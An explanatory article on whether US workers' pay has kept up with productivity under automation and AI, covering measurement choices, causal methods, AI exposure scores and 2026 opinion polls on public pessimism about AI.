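# Public pessimism about AI and the claim that automation has not benefited workers: the evidence on productivity, pay and working life

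## What exactly is being claimed when people say automation has not helped workers?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. Since the 1970s, workplaces in rich countries have adopted industrial robots, computers, office software and, from about 2022, generative AI (models that produce text, code, images or actions on request). Standard economic theory predicts that such tools raise pay in the long run, because workers produce more per hour and their time is therefore worth more to employers. Many people doubt that this has happened, and many expect AI to harm society. The dispute is older than AI, and most of the long-run data on it come from the United States.

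Put simply, the complaint is that machines made workers more productive and firms richer, but workers saw little of the money. Senator Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee wrote in *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025) that since 1973 US productivity had risen 150% and corporate profits more than 370%, while the average worker's real wage had fallen by nearly $30 a week. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Mark Takano extended the argument to AI in a press release, *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, which proposes the shorter week with no loss of pay.

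At least five claims sit inside that complaint:

1. Productivity did not rise: the technology never delivered much extra output per hour.
2. Productivity rose, but pay did not follow.
3. Technology caused the gap between productivity and pay.
4. Jobs became worse to do.
5. Society as a whole is worse off.

People in the debate combine these claims in odd ways. Two think tanks, for example, disagree about whether pay has fallen behind productivity but more or less agree that technology is not to blame. In *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025), the Washington think tank ITIF replied to the Senate staff that productivity and wages have not diverged at all when measured correctly, and that wages grew slowly because productivity did. *The Productivity–Pay Gap*, a running tracker from the Economic Policy Institute, which has union ties, reports that productivity has grown eight times as fast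 as typical pay since 1979. Yet in March 2024 two of the institute's economists, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer, denied that technology had much to do with the gap. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, they blamed weaker unions, an eroded federal minimum wage and other policy decisions.

### What would count as evidence

Statistics on output and hours are better at showing whether productivity rose than why. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, lists better skills, better management, larger scale and more capital, energy or materials alongside technology as reasons why output per hour can grow, so a rise does not prove that technology caused it. The headline figure also covers only the business sector. The Bureau leaves out government and non-profit bodies because statisticians estimate their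 output mainly from what they pay their staff, which implies almost no productivity growth whatever happens there. The figure would therefore miss any improvement that software made to the running of a public school. For AI there are also experiments on single tasks, but Rinehart (2026) warned in Senate testimony that gains on tasks do not automatically become measurable gains in productivity or wages.

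People can calculate whether pay kept up with productivity once they agree on whose pay to count and which prices to use when adjusting for inflation. Attributing a gap to technology also requires an estimate of what pay would have been without that technology, which pay data don't contain.

Pay data are almost useless for judging whether jobs became worse to do, because a warehouse worker's wage can rise while the pace becomes miserable. The relevant evidence is on work intensity (the effort and pace demanded in each hour), injuries, schedules, monitoring and control over one's own work, preferably for the same workplaces before and after a system was introduced. Even measures designed for this purpose are incomplete. For example, the index in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a paper that compares occupations' working conditions with their exposure to AI, omits job security, meaning, social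 relations, unstable schedules and emotional demands.

Assessing the claim about society as a whole requires all of this, plus evidence on how much consumers value what they buy above the price they pay and on what happens outside work. It also requires a judgement about how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, which data can inform but not settle. Workers could lose while society gained, or the reverse.

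### The measures, with invented numbers

Labour productivity is the value of goods and services produced per hour worked, adjusted for inflation in comparisons between years. If a town has five workers who each work 1,000 hours a year and together produce goods and services worth $200,000, its labour productivity is $40 an hour.

Of the $200,000, the workers receive $120,000, so the labour share is 60%. The rest goes to the owners of buildings, machines and software, and part of it only replaces what wears out. The workers' portion is compensation, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics defines to include employers' contributions to benefit plans as well as wages. The difference matters in the United States, where employers pay for much health insurance. Stansbury and Summers (2017), in *Productivity and Pay*, point out that benefits took a rising share of compensation after the war, especially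 in the 1960s and 1970s, so comparing productivity with wages alone makes the gap between productivity and pay look larger than it was. Another problem with a weekly wage, the measure in the Senate staff's complaint, is that it falls when people work fewer hours.

Suppose the five workers receive $14, $17, $20, $25 and $44 an hour. The mean is $24 and the median, the pay of the person in the middle, is $20. The one high earner pulls the mean above the median, and high earners do the same in real economies, to varying degrees. *Decomposing the Productivity-Wage Nexus in Selected OECD Countries, 1986-2013* (Uguccioni and Sharpe, 2016) puts the mean hourly wage at about 140% of the median in the United States in 2013 and at 104% in Denmark in 2010.

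The median is the natural measure of a "typical worker", but the US series for median compensation starts only in 1973. For earlier years, economists use the average for production and nonsupervisory workers, who make up roughly 80% of the private-sector workforce. This average is a decent stand-in, but it can differ from the median. According to Stansbury and Summers, the average was $26.61 an hour in 2015, while the median was $22.04. Some evidence also suggests that employers leave salaried staff out of the category even when those staff supervise nobody.

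Ten years later, the median worker's pay has risen from $20 to $26.88, but consumer prices have risen 28%, so the new pay buys what $21 bought before. The price index used for this conversion is called the deflator, and there is more than one. An index covering everything the town produces, including machinery that households never buy, rose only 25%, which would put the median worker's real pay at $21.50. The consumer index is suited to measuring living standards, and the output index to measuring what labour costs the firm. Even two consumer indices can give very different results. In their VoxEU column, Stansbury and Summers reported that switching from one to another raises the measured growth of US median compensation between 1973 and 2016 from about 12% to about 26%.

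### An identity that ties pay to productivity

These quantities fit together exactly. Uguccioni and Sharpe begin with an identity for average pay and then extend it to the median, which gives:

*median real pay per hour = output per hour × labour share × (output prices ÷ consumer prices) × (median pay ÷ mean pay)*

Output per hour times the labour share gives the average worker's pay, measured in what the economy produces. The ratio of prices converts that into what the worker can buy, and the last ratio converts the average worker's pay into the median worker's. The equation holds by definition, provided that all the terms cover the same workers and the same kind of pay.

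When changes are modest, growth in a typical worker's real pay approximately equals productivity growth plus the percentage changes in the labour share, in output prices relative to consumer prices, and in typical pay relative to mean pay. In the invented town, output per hour rises to $48 at the old prices, or $60 at the new ones. The labour share falls to 56%, so mean pay is $33.60 an hour.

| | Start | Ten years later | Growth per year |
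|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, at starting prices | $40 | $48 | +1.8% |
| Labour share | 60% | 56% | −0.7% |
| Output prices ÷ consumer prices | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.2% |
| Median pay ÷ mean pay | 0.83 | 0.80 | −0.4% |
| **Median real pay per hour** | **$20** | **$21** | **+0.5%** |

In this town, productivity grew 1.3 points a year faster than the median worker's pay. Of that gap, 0.7 points went to owners of capital, 0.4 went to better-paid colleagues, and the remaining 0.2 is the difference between two price indices. The claims that "the bosses took it" and that "the top earners took it" are therefore both partly right.

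Household surveys usually record earnings without employers' contributions, so Uguccioni and Sharpe need an extra term for those contributions, which also absorbs other mismatches between surveys and national accounts. Money that replaces worn-out equipment is not available for pay, and depreciation has taken a growing share of output, so many economists prefer net productivity, which subtracts it. Stansbury and Summers think gross figures make the gap between productivity and pay look misleadingly large.

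The bigger limitation is that the decomposition is an identity, so, as Uguccioni and Sharpe warn, it cannot justify any statement about cause and effect. The town's labour share might have fallen because of robots, a merger that left only one employer, or the collapse of a union. Technology could also affect every term at once, and in opposite directions. In the same year, software might raise output per hour, shift income towards capital and favour the best-paid staff. Knowing which term is largest therefore does not show how much of it software caused.

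### What would pay have been otherwise?

The town's median pay rose from $20 to $21 an hour while software spread. Without the software, it might have reached $22, which would mean software lowered the median worker's pay by $1 an hour. Or it might have fallen to $19.50, which would mean software raised her pay by $1.50. The pay record is the same in both cases, so it can't show which is true. This is the counterfactual problem, and it applies equally to optimists who cite rising pay and pessimists who cite flat pay.

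Pay can fall behind productivity even if productivity growth still raises it, because something else may be holding pay down. Stansbury and Summers describe two extremes: "strong linkage", where an extra percentage point of productivity growth adds a full point to typical pay growth, and "strong delinkage", where it adds nothing. They tested whether pay grew faster in the years when productivity did, and found that over 1973–2016 an extra point of productivity growth went with 0.7 to 1 point of extra growth in median compensation. Pay still fell far behind productivity, but they think typical workers would probably have done worse had productivity grown more slowly.

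They also used the same variation to test whether technology caused the gap. If it did, and if faster technical progress shows up as faster productivity growth, the gap should widen most when productivity grows fastest. They found little sign of that, which counts against technology as the sole explanation. But the test depends heavily on the assumption that technical progress shows up in productivity growth. A machine barely cheaper than the worker it replaces can hold down her pay while adding almost nothing to output per hour, and this test would not detect that effect.

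According to Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the recent surprising gains in US productivity predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). If so, AI cannot have caused those gains or the fall in the labour share that preceded AI. The timing does not rule out older software as a cause of either.

### Comparing those who got the technology with those who did not

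Nobody can observe the town without its software, so economists look for a similar town that never bought any. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design. Suppose pay rose from $20 to $21 an hour in the town with software and from $19 to $21 in its neighbour. The estimated effect is $1 minus $2, a loss of a dollar an hour, although pay rose in both towns. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, illustrate the method with health insurance coverage in US states that did and did not expand Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The towns can start at different pay levels, but the method assumes that their pay would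 have moved in parallel without the software, and that nobody reacted before it arrived, for instance by freezing hiring a year early. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together beforehand, but Roth and colleagues caution that these checks often lack the statistical power to detect a real difference.

The simple version also assumes that what happens in one town doesn't affect the other, which is often false for technology. Workers laid off in one town look for jobs in the other and hold down pay there, and cheaper goods reach both. The subtraction then shows how one group fared relative to another and can miss effects shared by both. Software could raise pay across the whole country and still produce a negative estimate for the places that adopted it most. A separate problem arises when firms adopt in different years. The standard regression then partly uses early adopters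 as the comparison for late ones, and the estimate can even have the wrong sign if effects vary across firms or over time.

Researchers seldom have a clean list of who got AI and when, so they often sort occupations by an AI exposure score instead. These scores usually start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks in each occupation. A rater, now often a language model, judges whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose system could do that alone, one-half if it would need extra software, integration with company systems or the ability to process images, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks. A paralegal who spent half the week on drafting (1), 30% on searching the firm's own files (one-half) and 20% in court (0) would score 0.65. That does not mean that AI will take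 65% of the job. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, stress that exposure does not measure displacement or adoption, or forecast wages. Other scores use records of how people actually use AI, but only on one company's platform.

The one-half weight is a convention, and changing it greatly changes the results. Mouchel and colleagues recomputed the most widely used scores, which Eloundou and colleagues produced with GPT-4 in 2023, under different weights. At one-half, 36.2 million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. With no credit for tasks in that middle class, the count is 5.5 million, and with full credit it is 74.1 million. No data can settle the right weight, because the question is how much a speed-up that depends on unbuilt software should count today. The scores also depend on the rater. Court reporters fall from 0.96 in the 2023 scores to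 0.21 in one version of the index that Mouchel and colleagues built from seven newer models. When a study compares pay in "exposed" and "unexposed" occupations, these choices determine which occupations go in each group. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* acknowledges that the exposure measures it uses do not cover all robotics, mechanisation or algorithmic management, so a warehouse picker whose pace is set by a computer may well count as unexposed.

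## How pessimistic is the public about AI, and why?

More Americans expect AI to harm society than to benefit it, and a large majority expect it to reduce the number of jobs. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults about AI's effects over the next 20 years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 40% expected a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. Another 31% expected the good and the bad to balance, and 13% were unsure. Fewer expected a negative effect on their own lives (31%), and more expected a positive one (23%).

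Answers about jobs are much more one-sided. In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June, 71% said AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and 5% said it would lead to more (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Two years earlier, 64% had expected fewer jobs.

### How the question changes the answer

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent polls with random samples. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. The polls were Pew's June survey, a Gallup survey with Bentley University (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026), a telephone poll by Quinnipiac University (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), an academic panel survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and an Ipsos poll for two news organisations (ABC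 News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). In May, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens a similar question.

| Poll, 2026 | What it asked about | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February (5,119) | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| McClain and Park, June (3,488) | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
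| Gallup, May (3,270) | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July (1,320) | Impact on the US over 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University, March (1,397) | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% |
| ABC News, October (2,545) | Good or bad for society | 57% | not offered | 42% |
| The Economist/YouGov, May (1,549) | Optimistic or pessimistic about the long-term impact on society | 51% | not offered | 25% |

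Poll results depend heavily on whether people are offered a middle answer. Pew's February question and the Ipsos question are both about society, but Pew let people answer "equally positive and negative", while Ipsos made them choose a side. Ipsos's negative share was 17 points higher than Pew's, and its positive share was 26 points higher. This suggests that people who choose the middle answer lean slightly positive when pushed, though the comparison is rough because the polls also differ in date and wording. Offering a middle answer therefore lowers the share of people who are negative (40% against 57%) but raises the ratio of pessimists to optimists (2.5 against 1.4).

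The middle answer is also ambiguous. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and wreck the labour market may choose it, and so may someone who expects AI to do very little. For this reason *Beyond Killer Robots (2026)*, a nine-country study of support for military AI, measured perceived benefits and perceived risks with separate sets of four questions instead of placing them at opposite ends of one scale.

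Wording has an even bigger effect on answers about the most extreme worry, human extinction. In a September poll that Roser cites, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A month later, 33% told Ipsos that there was a "high risk" of human extinction. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 29 May to 1 June, 22% agreed that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, and half disagreed. People can be concerned about a catastrophe they think is unlikely, so the 73% figure is weak evidence of how many expect one.

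### Is opinion getting worse?

Since 2021 Pew has asked every year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The total has barely changed since then, but between 2023 and 2026 the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

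Other trends depend just as heavily on the starting point. In Gallup's polls, 39% now say AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as the 40% in 2023. Quinnipiac University's figure rose from 44% to 55% in eleven months, partly because fewer people declined to give an opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July 2026, so a change in the mix of respondents could not create a false trend. It found no significant change in the share expecting AI to harm the country.

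Expectations about jobs have worsened more consistently. Besides the seven-point increase Pew found, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 73% to 79% in a year in Gallup's polls and from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's.

Polls differ on whether younger adults are more pessimistic about AI than older ones. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, against 35% of people aged 65 and over. Ipsos, Annenberg and Gallup also found the youngest adults the most negative, and Gallup's figure for that group rose from 36% to 47% in one year. But YouGov found adults under 45 more positive than older people about AI's effects on their own lives and the economy.

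The most likely reason is sampling. YouGov lets anyone join its panel and pays members to answer, while the other four pollsters recruited people at random. Roser excluded open panels from his comparison because they can give badly wrong results. In his example, 20% of under-30s in one such poll agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its random panel. YouGov could still be right about young people and AI, but the four random samples found the opposite and should count for more.

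### Useful to me, bad for the country

Meanwhile, the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in the summer of 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, although Pew changed the question slightly in between. Thirty percent of all adults said chatbots help their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, about six in ten users feel more productive. Why would people who find AI useful expect it to damage society?

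The 30% whom chatbots help and the 40% who expect harm to society could be entirely different people, since the two groups add up to only 70%. Opinion differs sharply by use. In the Annenberg survey, among people who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, 29% expected a negative effect on the country and 29% a positive one. Among those who had not used it, 54% expected a negative effect and 9% a positive one. A March poll by YouGov (2026) found the same pattern, with 62% of people who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expecting mostly or entirely negative effects on society. These figures can't show whether using AI improves people's opinion of it or people who already like AI use it more.

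People who use AI, though, are about as pessimistic about its effect on jobs as people who don't. In the Annenberg survey, 57% of heavy users, 59% of light users and 58% of non-users expected AI to be bad for employment. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a national survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 83% of adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, as did 80% of those who had used a chatbot in the previous week. This is understandable, since a worker who uses AI to finish a report in half the time can see why her employer might need fewer people to write reports.

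Chatbot use does not explain why younger adults are more pessimistic either. Adults under 30 and those aged 30 to 49 use chatbots at similar rates (66% and 61%), and about a third of each group use them daily, yet the younger group is nine percentage points more likely to expect harm to society. The younger group does report a worse experience with creativity, with 20% saying chatbots hurt theirs and 25% saying chatbots help it.

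Another possible explanation, which has little to do with AI, is that Americans tend to view their own lives more favourably than other people's. YouGov notes this tendency on many topics. In its poll of 29 May to 1 June, 37% expected AI to affect them positively and 35% negatively, while 17% expected it to affect the economy positively and 41% negatively. Pew and Ipsos found the same pattern with quite different wordings, and Ipsos offered no middle answer. In both polls, the positive share minus the negative share was 16 points higher for respondents themselves than for society.

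The gap between what people expect AI to do to society and what they expect it to do to them need not reflect bias. Quinnipiac University found that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. If AI eliminated one job in ten, the 70% would be right, and so would nine in ten of the workers who expected to keep their jobs. People can also think AI will harm children or spread false information without expecting to suffer much themselves.

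A general habit of this kind, whatever its cause, can't explain a change over time unless the habit itself changed. It also doesn't explain the views of young people, who are the most negative age group about AI's effect on their own lives as well. Among under-30s, 37% expect AI to affect them badly, compared with 28% of people aged 65 and over.

### Fear for jobs, and doubts about who gains

Plenty of evidence links pessimism about AI to fear of job loss. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, job loss was by far the most common theme in answers to an open question about how AI would change things over five years. YouGov (2026), analysing the May poll for *The Economist*, found that 74% of people who were very worried about losing jobs their family depends on were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, compared with 35% of those who were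 not worried at all.

Worry about jobs can't fully explain the pessimism. In Pew's June survey, people aged 65 and over, most of whom no longer work, were the age group most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI (59%). In the YouGov poll, under-30s were more worried than older adults about jobs they rely on, yet more optimistic about AI overall. Some other fears are also more common. More of Annenberg's respondents expected harm to privacy (69%) and to children's safety online (61%) than to employment (58%), and Ipsos found that more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems (73%) than of it eliminating many jobs (65%).

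The belief that ordinary people won't share in the gains separates pessimists from optimists at least as well as worry about jobs does. In the May poll, 64% of people thought it unlikely that AI would produce economic gains that "benefit everyone", and 69% of that group were pessimistic about AI's effect on society. YouGov did not publish the matching figure for those who thought shared gains likely, but the poll's overall total implies that only about one in five of them were pessimistic. The gap between the two groups is therefore about 50 points, compared with 39 between the people most and least worried about jobs.

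There are two reasons to be cautious about that result. "Everyone" is a very high standard, since a technology that enriched nine people in ten would not meet it. Respondents also answered questions about shared gains and job losses immediately before saying whether they were optimistic or pessimistic, which may have encouraged them to judge AI on those grounds.

Other polls with different wording found similar results. Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal advocacy group, commissioned Ipsos to survey 1,533 people in the workforce in June. Its report, *AI at Work* (2026), found that 51% thought AI at work would only or mostly benefit owners and executives, while 6% thought most or all of the benefits would go to workers. In October, Axios and the polling firm CivicScience asked more than 7,300 adults online about six aspects of AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported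 that positive answers exceeded negative ones by 10 points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30 points on whether it would create more jobs. Growth was the only one of the six aspects on which opinion was favourable.

That combination is essentially the old complaint that automation raises output but workers see little of the gain, applied to the future. The expectation is understandable, since workers' share of US income is at a record low. It seems to depend on politics as much as on personal circumstances. In the Ipsos poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality, but answers hardly differed between income groups. Income matters more when people think about their own work. Groundwork Collaborative found that four in ten workers earning over $100,000 expected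 AI to improve their job, and that 10% of those earning under $50,000 expected it to replace theirs, twice the share among high earners.

### Distrust and the news

Most Americans have little confidence in the institutions that would have to prevent these harms. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that large majorities think AI companies promote their products to gain power and to replace human workers. People who doubted that government policy would keep AI in check were especially likely to expect job losses.

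The change of president offers a partial test of whether distrust drives pessimism about AI. Between 2024 and 2026, as the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with little or no confidence in government regulation of AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. By June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, and Pew described the Democrats' greater worry as new. This fits the idea that people's view of AI depends partly on who is in charge of it, although partisans may simply have followed their leaders on both questions. Distrust and pessimism also rose together among young adults in Gallup's surveys. In the same year, the share who believed AI does more harm than good rose by 11 points and the share with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41%. But among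 all adults, confidence in companies was the same in Pew's 2026 survey as in 2024, so it can't explain the growing expectation of job losses.

News coverage is the explanation with the weakest support. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) asserted that alarming headlines and predictions were clearly feeding the mood, but did not test this. Change Research found that people were 14 points more negative about the changes they expected from AI than about those they had already seen, and took this as a sign that fear-driven narratives had caught on. That may be right, but anyone who expects AI to become much more capable has reason to expect larger effects than today's, regardless of news coverage.

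Evidence is mixed on whether hearing more about AI makes people more pessimistic. In the Quinnipiac poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, against 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything, but the first group was also more likely to be very excited (12% against 3%). In the Annenberg survey, non-users had heard the least about AI and were the most negative. A convincing test would randomly assign people to read different coverage and then ask for their views, but none of these polls did that.

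### Other countries and the experts

Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, reported that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. Pew found less concern in many of the 24 other countries it surveyed.

*Conditional Values (2026)* analysed 24 national samples from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. The strongest and most consistent predictor of whether someone thought AI was good or bad for humanity was their general optimism about science and technology. Education, trust and demographic position also predicted opinions, but less consistently. This complicates the American results, because the comparisons above don't adjust for general outlook. Someone who is pessimistic about most things may say that AI will destroy jobs, that the rich will keep the gains and that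 society will suffer, without any one of these beliefs causing the others. In the poll that found 51% of respondents pessimistic about AI, general pessimism was also common, with 62% saying the country was on the wrong track.

However, Americans are optimistic about some uses of AI. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected it to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one, the only clearly favourable result among 13 areas. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found optimism about scientific advances alongside worry about jobs, and more people wanted to slow AI down than to stop it.

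AI experts are far more hopeful than the public. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by The Next Web (2026), 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts know more about what the technology can do, but many also earn their living from it, and these figures don't show how much each factor contributes to the gap. Their knowledge is also less useful for predicting who will receive the income that AI generates, which is the question that troubles the public most. The answer depends not only on the technology but also on labour markets, bargaining power and policy, subjects in which people who build AI systems have no special expertise.

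## Has workers' pay kept up with productivity?

In the United States, average pay has nearly kept up with productivity since the 1970s, but the typical worker's pay has fallen far behind. Economists on both sides of the debate agree on most of the underlying numbers but disagree about which comparison matters.

The best-known evidence is the tracker from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), last updated in July 2026. For productivity, EPI takes the income of the whole economy, including government and non-profit bodies, subtracts depreciation and divides by all hours worked. For pay, it takes the average hourly wage of production and nonsupervisory workers in the private sector and adds an estimate of their benefits. EPI adjusts the series for inflation with a chained consumer price index, which allows for people switching to goods that have become relatively cheaper (*Productivity and pay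 indexes*, 2025).

Both lines start at 100 in early 1948. Productivity rose from 216.8 in the last quarter of 1979 to 418.8 in the first quarter of 2026, an increase of 93%. Pay rose from 190.7 to 254.9 over the same period, an increase of 34%. Productivity therefore grew nearly three times as much as pay. These values do not support the eight-to-one ratio quoted earlier from the same tracker. Had typical pay grown as fast as productivity since 1979, it would now be about 45% higher.

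### When the gap opened

| Period | Productivity | Typical pay | Productivity index above pay index at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1979 to end of 1995 | +18% (1.1% a year) | −2% (−0.1% a year) | 37% |
| End of 1995 to end of 2005 | +23% (2.1% a year) | +11% (1.1% a year) | 52% |
| End of 2005 to early 2026 | +32% (1.4% a year) | +22% (1.0% a year) | 64% |
| Whole period | +93% (1.4% a year) | +34% (0.6% a year) | 64% |

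The productivity index was 14% above the pay index at the end of 1979, and about half of the widening since then happened before 1996. Productivity grew slowly in those years, but the pay index, which had reached 195.4 at the end of 1978, did not pass that level again until the end of 1998.

Pay did best, relative to the years before, during the computer boom. This fits Stansbury and Summers's finding that faster productivity growth tends to go with faster growth in typical pay. It counts against the simplest version of the complaint about automation, that machines raise output and firms keep the proceeds, because pay should then have done worst when productivity grew fastest.

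But unemployment was also very low in the late 1990s, and in a 2015 briefing paper EPI credited tight labour markets for the pay growth of 1995–2002. The quarterly figures give some support to that view. From the end of 1995 to the end of 2002, typical pay rose 11% and productivity 14%, so pay nearly kept up. Over the next three years productivity rose another 8% but typical pay did not rise, so fast productivity growth was evidently not enough by itself to raise pay.

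Most of the slowdown in typical pay growth since 1979 has coincided with slower productivity growth, which the chart's widening gap can obscure. Between 1948 and 1979, productivity grew about 2.4% a year and typical pay about 2.0%. Since then, the rates have been about 1.4% and 0.6%. Pay growth therefore fell by 1.4 percentage points, of which 1.0 point matches the fall in productivity growth and 0.4 points reflect a faster-growing gap. EPI blames policy choices for both the productivity slowdown and the growing gap, but the tracker's data cannot show whether that is right.

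The pandemic makes recent pay figures harder to interpret. The pay index jumped from 241.0 to 253.7 in the second quarter of 2020. *Has pay kept up with inflation?*, from the Hamilton Project, a policy group at the Brookings Institution, explains that average and median pay rose that year partly because the people who kept their jobs were better paid than those who lost them. The index is now less than 1% above that peak. Since the end of 2019, which is a fairer starting point, typical pay has risen 6% and productivity 12%.

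### Benefits, depreciation and the starting year

Some standard objections are good objections to other charts. Strain, in *The Link Between Wages and Productivity Is Strong*, takes apart a popular one that compares the wages of production and nonsupervisory workers with gross output per hour in the business sector. Productivity in that chart rises 124% between 1970 and 2012, and the hourly wage rises by 26 cents in 1982–84 dollars. Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, reports how much of the 2013 gap the Harvard economist Robert Lawrence could remove with each correction:

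- Using net output for the whole economy, divided by full-time-equivalent workers, removed 20%.
- Counting benefits as well as wages removed about 8%.
- Adding managers and professionals, with a broader measure of earnings, removed 30%.
- Adjusting pay for inflation with output prices removed 35%.

EPI's comparison of pay and productivity already accounts for benefits, subtracts depreciation and covers the whole economy. Benefits mattered a lot in earlier decades. In *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?*, Feldstein (2008) calculated that wages and salaries fell from 89.4% of US compensation in 1970 to 80.9% in 2006, so wages grew 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than compensation. Benefits have mattered much less for the median worker since 1979. According to EPI's *Growing inequalities, reflecting growing employer power, have generated a productivity–pay gap*, the median wage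 grew 0.35% a year between 1979 and 2019, and median compensation grew 0.38%.

For the second of those figures, EPI has to estimate the median worker's benefits, because nobody observes them directly each year. It assumes that they make up the same share of her compensation as they do for workers on average. If benefits have grown mainly for better-paid workers, the figure is too high.

Strain and EPI both prefer to measure productivity using net output, which subtracts depreciation. Using net rather than gross output lowers annual productivity growth in 1979–2019 by only about 0.2 percentage points, from 1.56% to 1.36%.

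Including the whole economy doesn't exaggerate the gap either. Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a left-leaning Washington think tank, answered this criticism in *The Productivity-Pay Gap and Phony Debates* (2024). He pointed out that productivity has generally grown more slowly in the whole economy than in the nonfarm business sector, so EPI's choice makes the gap smaller. Between 1973 and 2014, net productivity rose 72% in EPI's whole-economy series and 91% in a nonfarm business series by one of EPI's critics.

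The size of the gap also depends on the starting date. The economist Matt Rognlie, quoted in Scott Sumner's TheMoneyIllusion blog post *Pay/productivity gap graphs are nonsense*, objected that 1973 was an unusually good year for labour and that a chart starting in 1965 would show almost no fall in labour's share of income. That is a fair point about the labour share, but the typical worker's pay has lagged productivity from earlier and later starting dates too. In the tracker, productivity grew 145% and pay 58% from early 1965 to early 2026. The figures are 95% and 32% from early 1973, and 63% and 36% from the end of 1995.

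Very short periods are less informative, because a gap between productivity and pay that opens over a year or two may close again. Feldstein found that compensation takes about two years to catch up with a change in productivity, and that productivity and profits tend to rise faster than pay as an economy leaves a recession.

### Which prices?

The argument about price indices is harder, partly because it mixes a question of principle with a technical fault.

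Feldstein, a Harvard professor who was then president of the National Bureau of Economic Research, argued that pay and output must be adjusted with the same output price index to test whether firms pay for what workers produce. A competitive employer bases pay on the revenue an hour's work brings in, which depends on the price of what the firm sells. A company that makes machine tools does not earn more because rents or imported oil have gone up. Between 1970 and 2006, productivity in the nonfarm business sector grew 1.9% a year. Compensation grew 1.7% a year when adjusted for output prices, but only 1.2% when adjusted for consumer prices.

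*Workers' Compensation* (Sherk 2016), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, uses the example of a self-employed plumber who earns $50,000 to show how adjusting pay and output with different price indices can mislead. The plumber's pay is by definition equal to the value of his output. But in 1973 dollars, his pay is $10,500 using the consumer index and his output is $12,700 using the output index, so he appears to earn a sixth less than he produces.

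Part of that difference reflects how statisticians build the indices. Sherk notes that the older consumer price index was rarely updated for changes in shopping habits, and that it relies on a household survey in which people forget small purchases. The Federal Reserve prefers the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index, which avoids most of these problems. Rognlie observed that PCE prices had moved almost in step with the economy's output prices since 1973, while the index EPI then used had risen 15% more. The worsening that EPI reported in workers' terms of trade was therefore mostly due to a difference between the indices' formulas.

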